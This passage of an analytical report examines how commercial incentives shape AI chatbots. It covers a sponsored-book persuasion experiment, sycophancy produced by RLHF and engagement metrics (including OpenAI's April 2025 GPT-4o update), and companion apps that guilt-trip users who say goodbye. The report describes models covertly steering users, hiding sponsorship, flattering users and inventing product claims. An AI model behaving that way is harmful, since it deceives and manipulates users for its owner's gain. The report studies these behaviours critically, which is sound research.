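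Hedging about the alternatives was the tactic most strongly associated with people picking a sponsored book, followed by describing the alternatives flatly. These tactics may not have caused the picks, because the models chose their own tactics and may have chosen different ones for more persuadable people. If the associations hold up, a regulator who checked only the claims about the advertised product would miss most of the influence. Even the sentences about rival books could each be true and fair, so the slant shows only when someone compares how the model treats sponsored books and their rivals.

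When the models were told to conceal their aim, they used most of these tactics less. Sponsored picks fell by 20.5 points, and detection accuracy fell by about half. In the labelled group, some models instead presented the sponsorship as a sign of the book's quality.

### Did the steering hurt anyone?

To test whether people might enjoy a book that a chatbot had pushed on them, Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead. Across the groups, 30.3% to 38.7% of participants kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced participants, since people who had merely given in to a sales pitch should have been more likely to take the money.

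The same numbers also support a more modest reading. The sponsored book was picked at random from the five closest matches to the reader's request, so swapping one match for another may have made little difference to the reader. In every group, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book that would typically cost about seven, which suggests that few were strongly attached to their choice. Sponsorship is not random outside the laboratory, where the seller with the most to spend on promotion may be the one with the highest markup. A buyer steered towards a particular loan or insurance policy could also lose far more than the price of a novel.

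The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the choice again. The share of people keeping their book hardly changed after search placement, but it fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book at first. Most people stood by their choice, but some valued the book less once they knew how they had come to pick it. The fall was as large in the labelled group as in the others, so its members apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. The share fell by 3.2 points even after chat placement, where the model described every book neutrally, so people seem to hold a chatbot to a stricter standard than a search page.

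### What persuasion would earn

Suppose a seller pays the chatbot's owner a commission of $2 for each sponsored pick. The figure is only an illustration. At the rates in the experiment, 1,000 shoppers would bring in:

- $448 with search placement
- $536 with chat placement
- $1,224 with persuasion
- $1,110 with persuasion and labels
- $814 with concealed persuasion

An owner who already places sponsored products first would earn another $688 by letting the model argue for them. Labelling the sponsorship would reduce the total by only $114, while concealing it would reduce the total by $410. On these numbers, the owner profits from the model's arguments but gains little or nothing by hiding who paid.

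These sums don't include revenue lost when users leave. About 223 of the 1,000 shoppers would notice some bias. If eight of them cancelled a ChatGPT Go plan at $96 a year, the owner would lose more than the extra $688. But ChatGPT's advertising earns less than $2 per user each year, so if all 1,000 shoppers were on the free plan, all 223 could leave and the owner would still be ahead after a year. The fear of losing customers therefore protects subscribers much better than it protects free users, unless a scandal also drives away people who noticed nothing themselves.

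None of this shows that ChatGPT steers anyone. The researchers told their models to persuade, and OpenAI describes a system in which the answering model has no such instruction. The condition closest to ChatGPT's ads was chat placement, where the sponsored book came first among the chatbot's own suggestions. This is arguably more intrusive than ChatGPT's ads, which appear in a separate box. Yet it had little effect on what people picked, and the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same language. That result is reassuring about OpenAI's present design, but the experiment also shows how easily the design could be abandoned, since the researchers made neutral models persuasive by changing their instructions, without retraining them.

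### What could erode the separation

OpenAI has changed its position on advertising before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). In May of that year, he also said ads would be "a last resort" (Windpress, *AI enters the auction*, 2026). OpenAI announced its ad trial 20 months later. *OpenAI's New Business Model* links the reversal to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. Altman had not ruled out ads, but he had described them as something for hard times, and OpenAI now presents advertising as one pillar of a diversified business.

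Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day OpenAI's advertising trial began (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, which DT Next republished. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worries that later ones won't, because she thinks advertising income will give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She does not think advertising is immoral.

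Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. It promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, found that Facebook had made private information public through privacy changes it advertised as giving users more control. Hitzig thinks the stakes are higher with ChatGPT. People have told it about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, partly because they assumed it wasn't being used to sell them anything.

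One weakness of the comparison is that Facebook's parent company gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, while OpenAI gets about 4%. Most of OpenAI's money comes from people and firms who pay for good answers, and it would be reckless to risk that income for the 4%. Hitzig's argument gets stronger as advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue grows, as it did in late 2026.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers will always be independent of its ads. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them, and in August it wrote that these measures had remained strong. This is reasonable evidence that people tolerate the current ads, but it would be poor evidence that the answers had stayed neutral, because people who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust. In the e-book experiment, all the chat groups, including those the model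 was persuading, rated their experience higher than the search group did.

The most visible pressure is on the format of the ads. In its February announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. John Battelle, who has written about the search business since its early days, thought the first ads harmless but considered that reservation a very large loophole (*First Look at OpenAI Ads*, 2026). By the end of August, OpenAI was planning "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In September, it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users click on an ad to start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent.

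Sponsored Agents could technically satisfy answer independence, because ChatGPT's own answer doesn't change and a second chatbot does the selling. The user has clicked on an ad and should expect a sales pitch. But the setting resembles that of the labelled persuasion group, in which more than half of participants picked the sponsored book. Unlike those participants, the user has the advantage of seeing ChatGPT's independent answer before the selling begins. OpenAI could measure and publish how much of that answer users remember ten messages into a friendly conversation with the sponsor's chatbot.

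OpenAI's software also does some of the advertiser's work now. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an October change that lets OpenAI alter headlines, resize images and translate text to make an ad more relevant. These edits stay inside the labelled box, so they don't break the promise. But OpenAI now builds and improves systems for making ads more appealing, using the same kind of technology that writes the answers.

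The way advertisers pay puts a less visible pressure on answers. When an advertiser pays for views, OpenAI earns the same whether or not the answer makes the user more likely to buy. But most campaigns now bid for clicks and purchases, so the answer above an ad affects how much OpenAI earns from it. Separate code stops an advertiser's bid from reaching the answer, but it would not stop a manager from comparing two versions of ChatGPT and releasing the one that leads to more clicks. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, and it would breach the company's rule that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. An auditor who inspected only the ad system would miss it, because it would not require any change to that system.

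Hitzig proposes three remedies, all of which would take some of the decision away from OpenAI. Businesses that use AI for work employees once did could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. A board with independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over which conversations OpenAI may use for targeting. Or a cooperative could hold users' data on their behalf, as MIDATA, a Swiss organisation, does with its members' health records. The surcharge addresses the incentive itself by replacing the money ads would have brought in. The other two would restrict the use of people's data, but chatbots could still steer users as they did in the e-book experiment, where the models had only the current conversation to work with.

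### Agents that shop for the user

Some assistants now make purchases as well as recommend them. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of Americans made a purchase with some help from AI in December 2025, and an industry forecast that agents could bring in up to $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030. The industry has an interest in a high forecast, but it is fairly clear that AI's role in shopping is growing.

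The chatbot in the e-book experiment only gave advice and left the choice to the reader, so the experiment did not test agents that choose and buy for the user. If such an agent's owner collects commissions, the agent could favour the sellers who pay them, and the user would have less chance of noticing than the readers in the experiment did.

A reader talking to a persuasive chatbot could still see the rival books, even if it described them curtly, but a shopping agent that reports only what it bought shows the user no rivals. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly audit a conversational system unless they can see its objectives, constraints and logs. For a shopping agent, those logs would have to include the products it passed over and the commission each would have paid.

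## What happens when models are trained on approval and engagement?

The chatbots in the e-book experiment promoted certain titles because researchers had told them to, but training can produce a similar slant without any instruction. If a company rewards a model for replies that users approve of, then releases whichever version brings the most users back, the model may learn to flatter people even though nobody at the company asked for it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

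### How a rating becomes a behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training software scores each reply and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, including whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different people. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies, and how they use the product.

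Users' reactions therefore count twice, once in the reward and again when the company decides what to release.

People can't rate every reply a model writes in training, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a modest bias in people's ratings can grow from there. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the most common method, the reward model gives replies A and B scores r(A) and r(B) that fit this rule:

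Probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects it. The agreeing reply then gets a reward about 0.41 higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41β), where β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction.

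These numbers are invented, and a real reward would also include a signal for accuracy, which could outweigh the raters' bias. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% at β = 5, because training would have little agreement to amplify.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or partner), reported in 2023 that choosing replies with a reward model trained on user behaviour lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when those users were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest.

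### Two ways to fix a spreadsheet

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot why their household budget spreadsheet gives the wrong total. Version A only identifies the faulty cell. Version B praises the user's organised approach, lists some possible causes and offers to explore them together. The following results are invented.

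| Per 1,000 users | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 900 | 700 |
| Messages sent | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 100 | 130 |
| Users who return the next day | 230 | 290 |

Version B does better on every measure except problems solved, the only one the company can't easily observe. The figures for returning users are based on the assumption that a fifth of people whose problem was solved come back with a new question, and half of those whose problem wasn't solved come back to try again. Under this assumption, version B brings back more people only because it solves fewer of their problems.

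The revenue model affects how attractive version B is. A company that sells advertising can place more ads in 7,000 messages than in 2,000. For a company that charges a flat subscription, the 5,000 extra messages add costs but no direct revenue. But the company wants users to renew, and may treat ratings and return visits as signs that they will.

### When people use more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company that only wanted to make its users happy could still choose badly. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest emptying a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

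In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, who look at a stream of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self, who gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the content's moreishness. On average:

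Items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The first term in each line covers the time the user wanted to spend. The second covers the time after that, when the user would rather have left. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
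| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it makes the content steadily more moreish, sessions lengthen until the considered self decides that they aren't worth it and quits. In this example, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. When moreishness and quality rise together, though, longer sessions are a good sign up to a point.

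This argument doesn't depend on a profit motive, which is a reason not to blame revenue alone. A charity that judged its chatbot by how long people used it would make the same mistake. But a company that earns more from longer sessions has less reason to look for it.

The model was designed for feeds, where the next item arrives by itself. It fits chatbots less well because users have to type something to continue, though a reply that ends with a question makes this easier. The model also suggests that return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, since the considered self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this expectation is accurate. A user may expect too much from the next conversation if a chatbot has wrongly told them that their business plan is brilliant.

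### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI writes that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable replies. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made it worse.

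The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four OpenAI employees who said that users preferred this version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to keep conversations going. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success.

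This is the clearest public case of a metric shaping a model's behaviour from training through to release. OpenAI included user approval in the reward, training produced a version that pleased users, and OpenAI released it because users liked it. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising income can't have been the cause. The hope of growth may have been, since a company that isn't yet profitable has good reason to care how many people return.

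The rollback is evidence against a strong form of the sorting claim, because OpenAI withdrew a version that its own tests had shown to be popular. It also promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. But the flattery was extreme enough to provoke a public backlash within days, so keeping that version would also have hurt OpenAI. A smaller shift in the same direction might have made users return more often without anyone complaining, and we can't tell from this episode whether OpenAI would have reversed it.

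### Training models to win customers and votes

Businesses and campaigns that use AI also have their own metrics. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news. The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

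They tested each trained model against its untrained version on new subjects. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. A separate AI model checked the messages for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
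| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six rows even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model invented a silicone case for a watch. El and Zou also found that, after training, both models produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

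The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose by 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The abstract also reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which sounds more alarming because it starts from a small base, rising from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

The results don't establish that lying caused the gains in audience approval. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly more successful, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The main comparison was with untrained models, so some of the extra falsehood might come from further training on the models' own writing rather than from the audience's choices. A check with real people supports the gains themselves. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520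 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The experiment does show that an audience that can't check the facts gives a model no incentive to stick to them. In the sales task, the simulated buyers never received the watch case, so they couldn't object that it wasn't silicone.

### What flattering advice does to people

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel is in much the same position as those buyers, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and the user can't easily tell whether its verdict is fair. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided they were. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Not counting replies that took no clear position,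 they also endorsed 47% of the statements in a second set that described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either took their side or opposed it. After eight exchanges, those with the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the opposing chatbot, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and reported being 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because the feature that causes harm also attracts users.

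That conclusion depends on what the agreeable chatbot was compared with. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no balanced chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have been avoiding condemnation more than seeking flattery. The design also can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people less willing to apologise than no chatbot.

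In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others decided after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Even slanted advice contained some facts and counterarguments, and people seem to have taken the slant into account. Accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a right answer.

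When a more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, the benefit disappeared, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chatbot. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

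The two studies are reasonably consistent if people want a chatbot that is mostly on their side but dislike being fawned over. In that case, competition for users would push companies towards moderate sycophancy but no further. However, most of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were less personal than a falling-out with a friend, and people may enjoy flattery more when their own conduct is at issue. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show the effects of months of agreeable advice.

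### How users rated risky conversations

In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude without exposing the users' identities. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions they would normally make by their own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

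Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. So many people use chatbots that this could still affect a lot of them. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

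The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and appeared to regret it. For example, some sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false.

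Ratings miss any harm that users notice only after they give the rating, which is a more specific problem than people liking flattery. Many people who take a model's advice and send a message they regret will realize the mistake days later, outside the conversation they rated. A company that trains on those ratings will already have counted the advice as a success.

Users who click thumbs up or down aren't typical, though, and they rated whole conversations rather than the replies that caused concern. The data also don't show how they would have rated a more careful answer. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models, the users or the topics had changed.

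They also tested whether a reward model would pass on the users' bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Selecting by reward didn't much change how often the answers were disempowering. This reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, didn't reproduce the users' bias, but it didn't reduce disempowerment much either.

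### How much of this is due to revenue?

Chatbots can become sycophantic without advertising. Claude has no ads, and its users still gave higher ratings to conversations that might mislead them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people's ratings in training data tended to favour replies that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis has no term for revenue. A university that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would also make it sycophantic.

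Tests of current models support this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The companies, which include Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek, earn money in very different ways, so the behaviour their models share probably has a common cause. The most likely cause is that people prefer agreement and companies train models on what people prefer.

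The survey also found no upward trend since 2024. Other measurements from 2026 suggest that sycophancy fluctuates rather than growing steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's audit scored Claude Opus 5 at 1.77 and the newer Opus 5.5 at 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The Gemini and Claude scores come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether Google's models flatter more than Anthropic's.

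Revenue is more likely to affect how much sycophancy a company leaves in its models. The company decides how heavily users' ratings count in the reward, which metrics determine whether a model is released, and how much to spend on correcting known biases. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop training from making sycophancy worse. A company that used it might lose some thumbs-up ratings and perhaps some return visits. OpenAI's 2025 update instead gave ratings more weight, at a time when return visits were a main measure of success.

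So the evidence supports a limited version of the sorting claim at the training stage. The bias towards sycophancy comes from human preferences, and a company's commercial goals can lead it to amplify or tolerate that bias. If that is right, replacing advertisements with subscriptions wouldn't remove sycophancy, because subscribers also like to hear that they are right.

Nobody has yet measured the separate effect of advertising. The 102-model survey mostly accessed models through APIs, which bypass many of the settings in a consumer app. Its trend also covers the whole market, which could hide a change at OpenAI after ads arrived in February 2026. A better test would put the same personal questions to the consumer versions of ad-funded and ad-free chatbots, repeat them after each update, and check whether the gap between the two groups widens as advertising income grows.

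## How does users' dependency become revenue?

Flattery may bring users back to a chatbot while leaving them free to quit. If they come to depend on it, its owner can charge them more or keep customers who would otherwise leave. Users may depend on a chatbot because they are attached to it, find it hard to switch to a rival, or have lost the skill to manage without help. Researchers have found some evidence of all three kinds of dependency, but much less evidence that companies earn more as a result.

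### Attachment to a companion

Companion apps are an obvious example because they sell a relationship. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used five of the most popular apps as a new user would and recorded 276 instances of design that favoured the company at the user's expense. In Paradot, users learn that their companion is forming memories of them, then see a subscription offer when they click to view those memories. All five apps use an in-app currency, which makes it harder for users to tell how much they have spent. Nomi's companion answered "please don't go!" when the researchers typed that they were going to unsubscribe.

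De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that pleas like this appeal to people's urge to look after others as well as to their own need for company. An earlier paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), tested what such pleas do. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two coders judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving.

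| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Flourish, the only app with neither ads nor paid extras, produced no manipulative replies, as the sorting claim would predict. But it is also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so the result may reflect its purpose as well as its lack of revenue. Among the three apps with ads, the rate of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% to 59%, which suggests that a company's other choices matter a lot.

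The team then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is therefore relative to a very low baseline, and people stayed 82 seconds longer. Curiosity and anger explained why they stayed, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to go.

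Those 82 seconds may not be worth much to the company. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to quit the app. The average rating was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a companion begged the user to stay and 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm. Begging had kept people only about 26 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell, so it might lose the company a subscriber for very little extra attention. The promise of one more thing scored 43, no worse than a neutral reply, so a company could use it to lengthen sessions with little apparent risk.

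The tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This result is poor evidence about dependency, because people can hardly have come to depend on a chatbot in five minutes. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, which is evidence against the idea that most users are trapped.

Interviews give more direct evidence that attached users pay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) reports on 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. One woman's companion would argue with her and then block her, and she used her free daily messages trying to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast", she said, and after that she had to pay. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers'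 reliance on companions, considered "spending money I did not really have" to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions.

These accounts show that attachment can lead to payment, but not how often it does. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships, and saw only the excerpts participants chose to share. We also don't know why the companion argued. The company may have wanted to sell messages, or the model may have learned to quarrel from romantic fiction. Message limits also have an innocent purpose, since every reply uses computing power.

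*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) examined 334 Reddit entries about addictive use. Of the 197 that described symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the user's thoughts, 32% described conflict with the rest of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. Immersive role-play was the main problem in 125 entries and attachment to a companion in 86, so some of the addictive use resembles compulsive gaming more than love. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, their percentages don't show how common it is. They also relied on people's own descriptions and did not measure spending. They found a screen on which Character.AI warned departing users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

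### Does heavy use make people lonely?

If using a chatbot made people lonelier, and loneliness made them use it more, the product would create its own demand. Without that extra use, a company would gain little from its customers' loneliness.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. In the regression, each additional unit of daily use went with an increase of 0.03 in loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 in emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5.

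However, participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so people who were becoming lonely for other reasons may have talked to it more. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because every group used one. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month. The researchers think holidays or the season might explain this.

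Longer use may not mean greater dependency. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text, but reported less emotional dependence for the same amount of use. This difference faded among the heaviest users.

AI companions may also relieve loneliness, as their makers advertise. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A lonely user who pays for that relief may be getting good value, at least in the short run.

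*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives firmer evidence about demand. The researchers altered one model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, somewhat above that of a typical 2025 model.

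A company can therefore increase people's desire for companionship by changing how its model talks. The link to revenue is still an inference, because Kirk and colleagues asked people about their intentions rather than their purchases.

### The cost of moving

People become attached to a companion partly through a shared history, which is difficult to move to another service. Another user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* could have recreated a character on a different service, but thought it "would not feel like the same companion". However, *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users who had formed relationships with ChatGPT sometimes took their companions to other platforms when updates changed the companions' behaviour.

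Users with no emotional bond to an assistant also face switching costs. Suppose two equally good assistants each cost $10 a month, and a user would need $60 worth of time to rebuild their saved memory and workflows at the other company. The current provider can raise its price to about $15 and keep the user for a year, because the extra $5 a month adds up to $60. If the user expects to need an assistant for two years, the provider can add only about $2.50 a month before switching becomes worthwhile.

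The same calculation explains why prices often start low. A new customer will be worth an extra $60 once settled in, so competing firms will offer up to $60 in discounts or free months to sign them up. Economists call this a bargain followed by a rip-off, and Paul Klemperer analysed it in the 1980s. In the simplest model, the customer loses nothing overall because the early discount equals the later markup.

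In practice, customers can lose in several ways. Those who don't foresee the price rise may choose a provider they would otherwise have avoided. They may also stay with a worse product. If a rival's assistant is worth $4 a month more to a user, the gain over a year is $48, which is less than the $60 cost of switching. And a company that profits from that switching cost has a reason to make leaving harder, for example by offering poor tools for exporting data.

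Switching costs don't always raise prices. A company that charges everyone the same price can raise it to earn more from existing customers or lower it to attract new ones, and in a growing market new customers may matter more. Studies of other industries have found effects in both directions. Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut the price of American toll-free services when customers became able to keep their numbers after switching provider, so switching costs had kept prices up. In 2009 Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi simulated competition between supermarket brands and found prices up to 18% lower with switching costs than without them.

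The $60 figure will be too high for many people when applied to a chatbot's memory. Someone who has told a chatbot their job, diet and preferred tone can copy those facts into a rival chatbot in a few minutes. But someone with two years of project notes has more to move and may not know which details have been improving the answers.

Custom workflows are expensive to move to another model because the new model may follow the same instructions differently. If a small business has an assistant that reads invoices, checks them against orders and drafts replies to suppliers, the business can easily copy the instructions, but someone has to test every step again. AI agents may reduce this cost by doing much of the testing themselves.

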